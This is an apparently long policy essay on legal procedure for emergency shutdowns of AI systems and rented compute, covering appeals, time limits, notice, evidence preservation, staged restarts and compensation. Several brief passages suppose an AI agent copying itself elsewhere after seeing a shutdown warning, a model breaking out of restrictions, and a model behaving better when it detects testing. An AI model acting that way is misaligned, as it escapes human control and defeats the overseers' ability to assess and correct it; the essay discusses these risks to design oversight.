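In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a research group, examined deleted comments from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal, depending on the country and platform. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted each comment. About 95% of the deleted comments were legal even in Sweden, which had no law like Germany's NetzDG, so the study is poor evidence that legal pressure caused the deletions.

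The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024. It requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts, to offer a free appeal, and to send the reasons to a public database. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues analyzed 131 million entries from November 2023 and found that the overwhelming majority cited a breach of the platform's own terms of service, not illegal content. The database doesn't include the removed posts, so outsiders can't check whether a decision was right.

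The European Commission has reported that platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions on appeal, about 30% of those that users challenged. Users presumably appeal most often when they have a good case, so the error rate for all removals is probably much lower. The number does show that people will appeal when doing so is cheap and easy.

### The first months of the Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act combines immunity for removal with penalties for failing to remove. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, along with known identical copies. The maximum fine is $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material was lawful, and it has no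 counter-notice procedure.

Deciding whether an image is unlawful can require facts the platform doesn't have, such as whether the person shown once displayed it in public. The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) noted that the answer may be highly fact-specific or legally uncertain. Platforms have 48 hours to decide and can be fined only for leaving the image up, so most will probably remove it. Congress may have wanted this, since a victim can suffer severe harm while an image stays online and an uploader usually loses little when it is removed.

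Early enforcement has mostly concerned platforms that remove too little. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In September it asked the public to report platforms that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). An FTC attorney also recommended that platforms number each request so victims can track it, according to the National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026). These steps will help victims, but they won't measure how many lawful images platforms remove.

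### Would compute providers behave like website hosts?

| | Website host | Compute provider | Effect on the risk of over-suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Often millions, mostly strangers | Fewer, and the largest have account managers | Lower |
| Value of one customer | Usually a few dollars a year | Up to tens of millions of dollars a year | Lower for large customers |
| What it can inspect | The page or file itself | Usage and network traffic, but rarely the content | Higher |
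| What a rival gains from a false complaint | A competing page disappears | A competing service or training run stops | Higher |
| Cost of a mistake | Usually one post or file | Possibly everything the customer runs | Fewer mistakes could do more harm |

A provider can call a large developer before acting and won't want to lose the developer's business, so it is more likely to suspend too late than too readily. Likewise, the services that resisted bad copyright notices were the ones that received few notices and wanted to keep their users.

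The comparison with website hosts fits small customers much better than large ones. A startup that spends $2,000 a month brings a large cloud company little revenue, so the company might suspend it after an alarm that would only prompt a phone call if the customer were a frontier developer. Banks have dropped small customers for similar reasons. Protections against over-suspension should therefore focus mainly on small and medium-sized AI companies.

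At the earlier illustrative price, a wrongful one-day suspension would cost a developer renting 25,000 chips $1.2 million of computing, as much as 24,000 wrongful removals that each cost a user $50. A provider could therefore have a far lower error rate than YouTube and still do more damage.

Rivals could also gain more from false alarms than from false takedown notices. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 55% of the copyright notices to Google in a 2006 study involved disputes between competitors. Removing a competitor's web page might win a few sales, but stopping its AI service for a day could win a hospital contract or delay a product launch.

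Compute providers rarely see what a customer's model is doing, so they usually can't settle a complaint by looking at the content, as the one careful Dutch provider did. But they can sometimes check a complaint against their own records. If a company says that a customer's machines attacked its server at 2:14 a.m. and the provider's logs show no connection between those machines and the server, the complaint is probably wrong. A logged connection might still be part of an authorized security test that the complainant doesn't know about, just as someone who files a copyright complaint about a video may not know that its maker had a license.

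### Making false complaints costly

Section 512 makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing liable for the resulting damages. In 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second YouTube video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal Music had YouTube remove it, and YouTube restored it about six weeks later, after she sent a counter-notice. Lenz sued, and in *Lenz v. Universal* the Ninth Circuit held that senders must consider fair use before they complain. But a sender who sincerely believes the use is unauthorized can avoid liability, even if that belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018, more than a decade after the removal.

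Some claims over false takedown notices succeed. In 2004 a federal court held that Diebold, a voting-machine maker, had misused the takedown procedure to suppress embarrassing material. But online services told Urban and colleagues that suing was slow and expensive, and that they would probably recover little.

A similar rule would be too weak to deter false alarms about AI computing. Suppose a rival gains $500,000 by raising a false alarm that halts a developer's machines for a day, and has a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over it. If losing would mean paying $1.2 million in damages, the rival's expected cost is only $120,000. Damages would have to exceed $5 million to make the false alarm unprofitable.

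A suspension statute could provide for multiplied damages when a complainant lies. But it should protect those who make honest mistakes, because a hospital under attack shouldn't need a legal opinion before it calls the provider.

Checks before a suspension would probably achieve more than lawsuits afterwards. A complainant should give a name, a phone number the provider can verify independently, and the times and network addresses of the attack. The Dutch test shows that a form is useless if nobody checks the answers. In an emergency, a provider could call the victim's main switchboard and search its own logs within minutes.

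The provider or agency should also track each complainant's record. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to stop processing a person's complaints for a reasonable period if that person frequently submits obviously unfounded ones. A compute provider should still consider such complaints, since even an unreliable complainant can suffer a real attack, but it could require independent evidence before acting.

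Requests from trusted senders also deserve some caution. In the study of Google's web search, more than 95% of the requests came through a program for trusted senders, yet more than a quarter of the sample was questionable.

### Appeals and reports

A counter-notice would work better for compute than it has for copyright, because most AI companies would notice a suspension immediately and the larger ones have lawyers and engineers who can respond. But the copyright timetable would be far too slow. Its wait of 10 business days normally means losing two weeks, or $16.8 million of computing in the 25,000-chip example. An appeal should go within hours to someone who can order the machines back on, and the customer shouldn't have to give its address to an anonymous complainant.

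That person should be independent of the provider. In an experiment described by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a similar arrangement for online content. Creators paid a deposit to take a removal to an outside adjudicator, and the platform covered the cost if the creator won. More creators challenged removals, and more cases ended correctly. A small AI company could benefit from the same arrangement if the deposit were low, though a compute case would need an adjudicator who understands network evidence.

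Copyright law also requires hosts to have a policy for terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. A suspension law should count only incidents that an agency has confirmed toward termination. Otherwise, a rival could get a customer permanently removed by complaining often enough.

The clearest advantage compute suspensions have over copyright takedowns is in reporting. Section 512 doesn't require hosts to publish the notices they receive, so researchers have relied mostly on the few companies that share them voluntarily. Emergency suspensions should be rare enough for an agency to examine each one. Providers could give it the original complaint, the evidence they checked, the length of the suspension and what investigators later found. They should also report the complaints they rejected, because otherwise the agency would learn about harmless workloads that providers stopped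 but not about dangerous ones they left running.

The agency could publish totals every few months and release details once they would no longer help attackers or expose a customer's trade secrets. Separate figures for small and large customers would show whether providers were suspending startups' machines more readily than frontier developers' machines.

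## Time limits, review and notice to customers

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give a company two ways to challenge a shutdown order, but the company would have to obey the order while it waited for a decision. Britain's proposed shutdown clause would send some disputes to the High Court. Neither proposal sets an end date for shutdown orders.

### H.R. 9917, hour by hour

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) orders a developer to shut down a model at 6 p.m. on Friday, March 5, 2027. Under the U.S. House text, the developer must comply as soon as practicable. That evening it stops the model, saves the weights and monitoring data, starts notifying users and tells DHS it has complied.

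The developer has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to petition the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, because the bill allows 48 hours and makes no exception for weekends. The order stays in force meanwhile. If the developer files at the last minute, the Secretary has until the following Friday, March 12, to decide. If the Secretary doesn't respond by then, the petition counts as refused. The developer can also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, until May 4, 60 days after the order.

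The bill doesn't require DHS to give the developer its reasons or evidence, so the developer might spend the first days guessing what it has to disprove. The Secretary would also act through CISA's director both when issuing the order and when reconsidering it. Officials would therefore be reviewing their own decision, and they won't readily admit within a week that shutting down a famous company was a mistake.

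Treating silence as a refusal at least prevents a slow official from keeping the case out of court. The D.C. Circuit generally won't review an order while the same party is asking the agency to reconsider it, so without the five-day limit, a petition to the Secretary could delay the developer's court case indefinitely. The bill also seems to let a developer skip the petition and go straight to court. The court could pause the order under its ordinary powers, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Judges may also hesitate to let a system restart when DHS describes it as out of control.

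The order has no expiry date. DHS wouldn't have to review it as the evidence changed, and the bill contains no procedure for restarting the model. A developer that accepted the order in March and fixed the fault in June would have no express right to request a restart. At the earlier illustrative price of $1.2 million a day for 25,000 chips, $72 million of computing would go unused in the 60 days to May 4.

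Only the covered entity may petition. A hospital chain that relied on the model couldn't, even if the developer didn't fight the order because it wanted to stay on good terms with DHS. The hospitals might sue under the general law on challenging federal agencies, but DHS would have a good precedent against them. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers couldn't challenge federal milk-price orders, because Congress had provided a way for dairy companies to do so but had not included consumers.

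Congress could let any customer facing serious harm apply to DHS for a limited exemption, much like a sanctions licence.

### The High Court challenge in Britain

The British clause provides for an independent decision-maker from the start. In the Commons version published by the UK Parliament, the High Court could "make any order it thinks fit", including one that confirms, varies or cancels the requirements or imposes new ones. This power is broader than ordinary judicial review, in which judges mostly consider whether a decision was lawful rather than whether it was right.

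But the right to apply arises only when the minister closes premises or switches systems off because of a suspected offence. It doesn't expressly arise when the minister first directs an operator to shut down. The minister's duty to give the operator written reasons applies only in the same cases, although Parliament must receive a report within seven days giving the reasons for any direction. An operator that obeys a direction would therefore have fewer express rights than one the minister suspects of an offence, though it could still seek judicial review.

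The clause also doesn't specify how quickly the court must rule or whether an application pauses the shutdown. As in the American bill, a data center's tenants have no express right to apply. The Lords version has the same gaps and the numbering mistake in its court provisions. The wider bill has since reached its report stage in the Lords, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, so little time remains to fix them.

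Other amendments to the same bill show how Parliament could fill the gaps. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a government proposal for urgent regulations naming the companies that ministers may direct on national-security grounds. The regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The 28 days exclude any period when either House is away for more than four days, so the regulations could remain in force for longer without approval.

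Lord Clement-Jones proposed letting companies appeal to the Upper Tribunal if ministers penalized them for disobeying such a direction. The tribunal would decide the case on its merits and could substitute its own decision for the minister's. It could hear sensitive evidence without the company present, with someone else representing the company's interests. The appeal wouldn't cover the direction itself, but a suspension law could use the same procedure for shutdown orders.

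### How aviation, finance and food law limit emergency orders

US aviation law contains the same three numbers as H.R. 9917, but it protects the company better. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency that requires immediate action, it pauses the suspension while the holder's appeal continues. The board must decide that appeal within 60 days.

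H.R. 9917 gives the company 60 days to go to court but sets no deadline for the reviewer's decision, whereas the 60-day limit in aviation applies to the reviewer.

This aviation procedure doesn't cover every emergency order. The FAA's 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX applied to a type of aircraft rather than a company's certificate, had no fixed end date, and lasted 20 months.

A time limit on a suspension does little if the agency can renew the order whenever it likes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, can suspend trading in a stock without a hearing, but for no more than 10 business days. In the 1970s it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares for more than a year by issuing one short order after another. A shareholder, Samuel Sloan, sued, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the SEC couldn't keep renewing a suspension based on the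 same circumstances.

Sloan was a third party, not the company whose shares the SEC had suspended from trading. SEC rules also let anyone harmed by a trading suspension ask the agency to end it early. Under H.R. 9917, a third party would have no right to petition.

British food law puts the burden of going to court on the official. An officer who finds an imminent risk to health can close a restaurant kitchen immediately, but must apply to a magistrates' court within three days to keep it closed until the court decides. Otherwise the notice lapses, and the owner can reopen without hiring a lawyer and may be entitled to compensation.

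| Procedure | Who can start a review | Deadline for the reviewer | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | The covered entity | Five days for the Secretary; none for the court | The order continues |
| British shutdown clause | The operator or AI provider, after enforcement action | None | The shutdown continues |
| FAA emergency suspension of a certificate | The certificate holder | Five days on whether an emergency exists; 60 days on the appeal | The order continues |
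| SEC trading suspension | Anyone it harms | None, but the suspension is short | It ends within 10 business days |
| UK food-safety notice | The officer must apply to court | The officer has three days to apply | It lapses after three days |

The food-safety rule looks like the best default for AI. Unlike Britain's rule on holding suspicious bank payments, it doesn't end a hold merely because the decision-maker is slow. The suspension ends only if the official fails to file an application within three days, which an agency that believes it is containing a dangerous system should be able to do.

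### What the US Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, and a contractual right to use rented machines can count as property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court explained how to decide what process is due. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure. It ruled that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough.

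Under the same test, DHS could almost certainly stop an AI system before a hearing if the system was attacking hospitals. The developer's interest is large, and the risk of a mistake is substantial because most early alarms are false. But a hearing takes days, and the harm could occur in minutes. Phoning the developer first, however, would take little time or effort and might reveal that the attack is an authorized test, so a court could reasonably ask why officials hadn't done so.

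*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) concerned how soon a hearing must follow a suspension imposed without one. A federal banking agency suspended James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The law gave the agency up to 90 days from his request for a hearing to issue a decision. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that delay, partly because the grand jury's finding of probable cause made it unlikely that the suspension was baseless.

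An order under H.R. 9917 would not rest on such an independent finding. A developer could therefore argue that it deserves a faster hearing than Mallen got, especially since it could permanently lose customers after a week offline.

The developer could also demand to see some of the evidence. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The order followed a review by CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence, but that the government could keep classified material secret.

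The same court would hear challenges under H.R. 9917, so DHS would probably have to hand over its unclassified evidence even though the bill doesn't mention it. In an emergency, the court might well accept disclosure after the shutdown. Congress should still write the duty into the bill with a deadline, or developers will have to litigate to get evidence they needed in the first 48 hours.

Customers further from the order have weaker rights. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's right to public payments, and its residents faced having to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the decision affected them only indirectly. Hospitals that use a suspended model are in a similar position to those residents. If DHS orders a cloud company to stop a developer's machines, the developer has a better claim to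 a hearing, because its own work is the target.

None of these cases helps a developer whose provider suspends service voluntarily. The Constitution restrains the government, and a private company normally owes its customer only what the contract or a statute requires. If Congress gives providers immunity for voluntary suspensions, it should require prompt review in exchange, because immunity blocks the lawsuit a customer would usually bring to get a judge to consider the suspension.

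### Telling customers

H.R. 9917 would require the company to tell each operator and user, "to the extent practicable", about the order and how it might affect them. A notice on the login page might be enough for millions of casual chatbot users, but a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent scans needs a phone call, preferably before the service stops.

The duty applies to the company that receives the order, which may not know who ultimately depends on its model. For example, a hospital might buy scheduling software from a firm that gets the model through a cloud marketplace. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argued that most large firms run thousands of linked models and services and can see little of this supply chain. Each company that receives a notice should therefore have to pass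 it on to its own business customers.

Baroness Harding's proposed changes to the British bill, in UK Parliament's August list, are a reasonable starting point. They would require regulated companies to tell affected customers about a cyber incident within 24 hours of learning of it, and to advise them on how they could respond. That deadline is too long for hospitals. For a suspension, a useful notice would give the expected length of the outage and explain how to switch to another model and retrieve data.

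Secrecy can be justified at first, since a warning might help a malicious customer move the system or disrupt the search for copies. An AI agent that reads its developer's email might also see the warning and copy itself elsewhere.

Most reasons for keeping a suspension order secret from the developer disappear once the machines stop, because the developer can see that its service is down. Officials may still need to hide how they detected the attack or where else they are searching, but they can do that while telling the developer that an order exists. A sensible rule would let an official delay notice to the developer for up to six hours and require a judge's approval for a longer delay.

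The British government has proposed a useful test for when ministers can keep orders secret under a related power to make companies stop using a supplier's products. Under the amendments published by UK Parliament, ministers could forbid a company to reveal an order only if they considered secrecy necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security. They would normally have to publish a summary and their reasons, but could leave out details that might endanger national security or unreasonably harm a business. The amendments set no fixed time limit on secrecy, and a suspension law should include one.

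Some users, such as hospitals, need notice of a shutdown even when warning them could alert the AI system. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. Hospitals rehearse working without their computers, but staff need to know when to start. An official can tell a hospital that a service will stop in 15 minutes without explaining why. If even that might alert the AI system, the official can call at the moment of the shutdown.

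The agency would need an advance list of users for whom an interruption would endanger someone's life. Developers could compile it by asking their business customers, and it could also include emergency call centers and electricity grid operators. The list would be valuable to attackers, so the developer and the agency should keep it off any machine that the model can reach.

### Saving the evidence and the customer's work

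Under H.R. 9917's duty to preserve weights and monitoring data, the company under investigation would keep the evidence, because DHS wouldn't have direct access to developers' servers, as Anadolu Agency noted. DHS could still inspect the company's premises and subpoena its documents.

The duty to preserve evidence would begin too late. H.R. 9917 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and they would have to preserve evidence only after an order arrived. By then, routine clean-up software might have deleted the logs that showed how the incident began. The duty should begin as soon as the developer or the provider suspects a serious incident. It should also bind the provider, which holds the network traffic records. The bill doesn't cover providers when they only rent out machines.

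The developer also has an interest in preserving its work. A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other data it needs to resume. Suppose a run on the same 25,000 chips, which cost $50,000 an hour, saves a checkpoint every three hours. An abrupt halt would lose an average of an hour and a half of work, worth $75,000. Letting the run save first would avoid most of that loss but give a hostile system a few more minutes to act.

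The provider can reduce this risk by cutting outside connections first, then saving the checkpoint and the contents of working memory, and then stopping the machines. A colocation operator can't save anything from a tenant's machines, and cutting the power erases their working memory. If it can do so safely, the operator should close the network links and give the tenant or an investigator a short time to make copies before it cuts the power.

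Storing a copy of a model is cheap. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a full checkpoint might need 16 terabytes, which would cost $400 a month at $25 per terabyte. Theft is a more serious problem, because the copy could be a working version of a dangerous model. The provider should encrypt the copy and keep the keys somewhere else, so that nobody can run the model without the agency's knowledge.

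The law also has to override automatic deletion schedules such as Google's. The provider should keep everything until the last review or appeal ends, and should let the developer retrieve unrelated data within days.

### Restarting in stages

The British clause sets conditions for reopening a data center but doesn't specify who would approve the reopening or how quickly they would have to answer. Keeping a whole data center closed until one tenant fixes its model would also deny service to every other tenant, so these conditions should apply only to the workload that caused the emergency, and the rest of the data center should reopen as soon as it is safe.

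UK food law has a better procedure for lifting the closure of a business. Once the local authority is satisfied that the risk has gone, it has three days to issue a certificate lifting the closure. If the owner asks for a certificate, the authority must answer within 14 days and explain any refusal. AI developers would benefit from the same right to ask, but they would need an answer within two or three days.

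Before a suspension is lifted, the developer should show that it understands what caused the incident, has fixed it, and has revoked any credentials the system obtained. It should also tell the agency about any copies it knows of. It shouldn't have to prove that the model is safe in every situation, because nobody can prove that about any frontier model, including those still running. When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again, it similarly required specific changes to the aircraft's software and wiring and new training for pilots.

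Testing can show whether a fix works. Suppose a model broke out of its restrictions in 5% of test runs before the fix, and the developer now runs the same test 60 times without a breakout. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of 60 clean runs would be

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%

so the result is fairly good evidence that the fix helped. If the original failure rate was only 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 clean runs for similar evidence. A model that can tell when it is in a test may also behave better there than in real use, so the agency shouldn't rely on these numbers alone.

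A staged restart reduces the damage if the tests were misleading. The developer could first run the model without outside connections, then let a few supervised customers use it, and finally reopen it to everyone. At each stage, the provider would watch for the behavior that caused the suspension and could stop the model again without a new order. The developer might also offer customers an earlier version in the meantime, if it doesn't have the same fault.

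Each stage needs a deadline too, because an official who fears blame could leave a harmless model in the first stage for months. If the agency doesn't object within, say, two days of receiving the test results, the model should move to the next stage.

### An illustrative timetable

This timetable combines the strongest features of the existing systems. The times are illustrative, and no bill contains them.

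| Time after the suspension | What must happen | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The provider cuts outside links, saves the evidence and stops the workload; hospitals and other critical users get a call | The agency contacts critical users itself |
| 1 hour | The provider tells the developer, unless an official orders a delay of up to 6 hours | The provider pays a small fine but keeps its immunity |
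| 6 hours | If the provider acted alone, the agency confirms the suspension or ends it | The machines may restart, but their outside links stay closed for a few more hours |
| 24 hours | The agency gives the developer its reasons and unclassified evidence; the developer tells its other users | The developer can ask a judge to lift the suspension immediately |
| 3 days | The agency applies to a court | The suspension lapses |
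| 5 days | A judge decides whether the emergency is probably real, after hearing from the developer and any seriously affected customers | The developer may run the model without outside links until the judge decides |
| 10 business days after the judge's decision | The suspension ends, unless the agency proves to the judge that the danger continues | The staged restart begins |
| 60 days | A court gives its final decision on whether the original order was justified | The judge must approve any remaining restriction again each week |

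The ten-day rule is looser than the one in *Sloan*, because a judge could renew the suspension on the original facts if the danger still existed. A strict ban on renewal suits stock trading, where investors can read the SEC's warning and decide for themselves whether to buy, but people don't have that choice when an AI system is attacking their hospital.

The timetable would require a judge to be available at weekends, and the agency to prepare a court case while still handling the emergency. A developer that had done nothing wrong and rented 25,000 chips would lose $6 million of computing in the five days before the judge ruled. The agency could end the suspension sooner if the developer quickly showed that the alarm was false.

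## Compensation for customers suspended by mistake

A developer that loses three days of computing to a false alarm would normally sue the company that switched off its machines. Immunity blocks that lawsuit, so the developer bears the loss unless the government, an insurer or an industry fund pays.

Suing the federal government for negligence would rarely help these customers. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many such lawsuits but excludes claims based on an official's policy judgment, and a decision to halt a suspected rogue system would probably fall under that exclusion. The act also excludes claims for losses from a federal quarantine, an older kind of emergency isolation.

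### Emergency losses under the Fifth Amendment

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If officials took over a company's chips to run their own software, they would probably owe it money. The company would be less likely to receive compensation if officials only switched the chips off, because courts have often refused it when the government destroys or restricts property to protect the public.

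On December 31, 1941, the US Army demolished several oil companies' terminals in Manila as Japanese troops entered the city. The government later paid for the fuel and transport equipment but not for the terminals. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952) that the government didn't have to pay for them. The Army had wanted only to keep the terminals from the enemy, whereas the older cases that favored owners involved equipment the Army later used. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that "the public purse, rather than the individual, should bear the loss".

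For two weeks before the demolition, the Army had also controlled much of the terminals' business and restricted sales to civilians. The companies no longer claimed that this was a seizure. Similarly, an agency could order a provider to stop a workload without taking possession of the machines. The Court also relied on a 1909 case in which soldiers in Cuba had destroyed a factory because they thought it contained germs of a contagious disease. The owners recovered nothing, and the Court didn't mention whether the soldiers had been right.

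Peacetime cases can be just as discouraging. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that required landowners to cut down red cedars near apple orchards. The cedars carried a fungus that ruined apples but didn't harm the cedars themselves. The Miller family received $100 for removing their trees and kept the wood. They got nothing for the fall in their property's value, which they estimated at $5,000 to $7,000 (Fischel 2004, *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*). After finding the disease on a few cedars, the state entomologist could condemn every cedar within two miles of an orchard, including those with no sign of it.

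An order to halt every copy of a model because one copy had attacked a hospital would work in much the same way. A developer whose machines never posed any danger would have a better argument for compensation than the Millers, whose cedars could infect the orchards.

Compensation is even harder to get for temporary restrictions. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges must weigh factors such as the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A three-day suspension lasts less than 1% of a year, so a court might consider even a multimillion-dollar loss small compared with the value of the developer's contract.

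A customer that rents machines rather than owning them faces a further obstacle to compensation. During the First World War, the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel at a favorable price, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract, so Omnia received no compensation. If officials shut down a whole data center, its customers are in Omnia's position. A customer could argue that an order naming its own workload is different because the order directly targets its contract.

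### Police raids and a wrong address

Recent cases about police damage are closer to a mistaken suspension. In June 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, wrongly concluded from an IP address that a fugitive was using a computer in Amy Hadley's house. Her son came out, and Hadley told the officers that her security cameras showed nobody else inside, but they fired dozens of tear gas rounds through the windows and ransacked the house. This caused about $16,000 of damage, according to Reason's *Innocent Property Owners Deserve 'Just Compensation' When Cops Wreck Their Homes* (2026). The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected her claim in October 2025 because the police had a lawful search warrant.

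Investigators would often trace an AI attack through network addresses too, and could make the same kind of mistake.

A month later, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025). An armed fugitive had thrown Carlos Pena out of his print shop and barricaded himself inside. After a 13-hour standoff, police fired dozens of tear gas canisters into the shop, causing what Pena estimated was more than $60,000 in damage. The court held that the city owed him nothing because the police had acted reasonably and out of necessity. It did not decide whether the government can avoid paying whenever it uses its general power to protect public safety, known as the police power.

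Four other federal appeals courts have refused to recognize such a blanket exemption, but the owners lost in all four cases the Ninth Circuit discussed. The Federal Circuit's case matters most for a suspended developer, because that court hears appeals in most large compensation claims against the United States. In that case, federal officials seized a company's imported computer parts and kept them for more than four years. The court said the government couldn't avoid compensation merely by invoking its police power. It still rejected the claim, because the government may block goods with counterfeit marks that misrepresent their quality and safety.

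The Supreme Court declined to hear Hadley's and Pena's cases on October 19, 2026 (Buehler 2026, *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that it was still an "open question" whether the lower courts' approaches fit the Court's precedents (Times Leader, *State police powers don’t eclipse the Bill of Rights*). A developer might therefore win such a case one day, but counting on it would be unwise.

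The Institute for Justice, which represented both owners, argued that compensation isn't a punishment, because the Fifth Amendment covers property taken for a good reason and spreads the cost among everyone who benefits. The argument applies quite well to AI. If officials must act on uncertain evidence to protect the public, some of their suspensions will prove unnecessary, and it seems unfair for one customer to pay for a precaution that protects everybody. The argument is weaker for a frontier developer, which profits from building the systems that make the precaution necessary, than for a startup whose machines happened to share a network address with an attacker.

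### Statutes that promise payment

Congress can pay people even when the Constitution doesn't require it, and existing statutes do so on very different terms.

Section 706 of the Communications Act, the wartime power over telephone and data networks, lets the President authorize a federal agency to use or control a communications facility "upon just compensation to the owners" (U.S. Code, *Title 47—Telecommunications*). It doesn't expressly provide compensation when he only closes a facility, so a compensation rule copied from it would leave out almost every AI suspension.

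Its payment procedure is more useful. The President sets the amount, and an owner who thinks it is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest of what they believe they are owed. If the President offered $2 million to an owner who wanted $2.88 million, the owner would get $1.5 million without a lawsuit and could sue for the other $1.38 million. A small AI company might need that first payment to survive until the case ended.

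A similar law in the U.S. Code lets the government temporarily take over a licensed power project for the safety of the United States. The government must then pay compensation based on "a reasonable profit in time of peace", plus the cost of restoring the property. A compute law could likewise base compensation on the customer's contract price, since the price of replacement chips might jump during an emergency.

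Under Britain's *Food Safety Act 1990*, an authority that closes a kitchen in an emergency must compensate the owner for any loss from complying, unless its officer applied to a court within three days and the court was satisfied that an imminent risk to health existed when the officer served the notice. The officer's honest and reasonable belief that there was a risk does not remove the duty to compensate. But a risk can exist even if nobody would have fallen ill. By the same logic, an AI agent that held stolen hospital passwords would have posed a risk even if it was never going to use them.

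Under the version of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* in force in December 2017, British officials could issue a notice stopping the sale of goods for up to six months if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of safety rules. If there had been no breach, they had to compensate anyone with an interest in the goods, unless that person's neglect had led to the notice.

The neglect exception would work well for computing because it could deny payment to a developer that ran a realistic hacking exercise without warning its provider. Few binding safety rules exist for AI systems, so the breach test would work badly. A developer could lose control of its agent without breaking any rule, then demand compensation for being stopped.

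Both British acts send disputes over payment to arbitration, which would suit computing because the arbitrator could be somebody who understands server logs.

Animal-disease law provides compensation even when the danger is real. When US officials order a farmer to destroy a flock to control bird flu, the Department of Agriculture generally pays the birds' market value, but not for the months the barns stand empty. It pays nothing for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer gains by reporting an outbreak early. Since the end of 2024, a farm that has had an outbreak must generally pass an inspection of its precautions to qualify for payment in another one.

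A developer whose own system attacked people shouldn't be compensated for having to stop, but other customers affected by the shutdown might deserve compensation. If a colocation operator has to cut power to a whole row to stop a rogue agent, another tenant in that row is like a farmer with a healthy flock. Under the two British tests, that tenant would get nothing, because the danger was real and somebody may have broken a rule.

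When a private party asks for a shutdown, the law can require that party to guarantee compensation in case the shutdown proves to be a mistake. A US federal judge who grants a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction normally requires the requesting party to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the order proves wrongful. In 1990, for example, Nintendo obtained an injunction against Galoob's Game Genie, a device that let players alter Nintendo's games. Galoob won the case, and the courts awarded it the whole $15 million bond.

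Courts usually limit compensation to the amount of the bond, and the federal government doesn't have to post one. A bond would discourage a company from asking a court to stop a competitor on weak evidence, but a hospital under attack may not have time to arrange one. Judges can set a very low amount in such cases, but the suspended company then bears the loss.

| Model | When it pays | Main difficulty for computing |
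|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | The government uses or controls the facility | Switching machines off may not count |
| Food Safety Act | Always, unless a court confirms in time that the risk existed | Officials may hesitate if the money comes from their own budget |
| Consumer Protection Act, 2017 version | Nobody broke a safety rule and the claimant wasn't negligent | AI systems have few rules to break |
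| Animal-disease payments | Officials destroy the animals, even if the disease is present | Could reward a careless developer |
| Injunction bond | The court order proves wrongful | Doesn't bind the federal government, and the bond may be too small |

AI bills include very little from these models. The current U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act has no compensation clause, and Britain's proposed shutdown clause leaves compensation to the High Court. No AI proposal appears to set out which customers would receive compensation, for which losses and by what test.

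### A three-day claim

Suppose an agency wrongly halts a developer's 16,000 rented AI chips for 72 hours. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour, the rental value is

16,000 × 72 × $2.50 = $2.88 million

Prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract. The rental value would be $2.3 million at $2 an hour and $4.6 million at $4 an hour.

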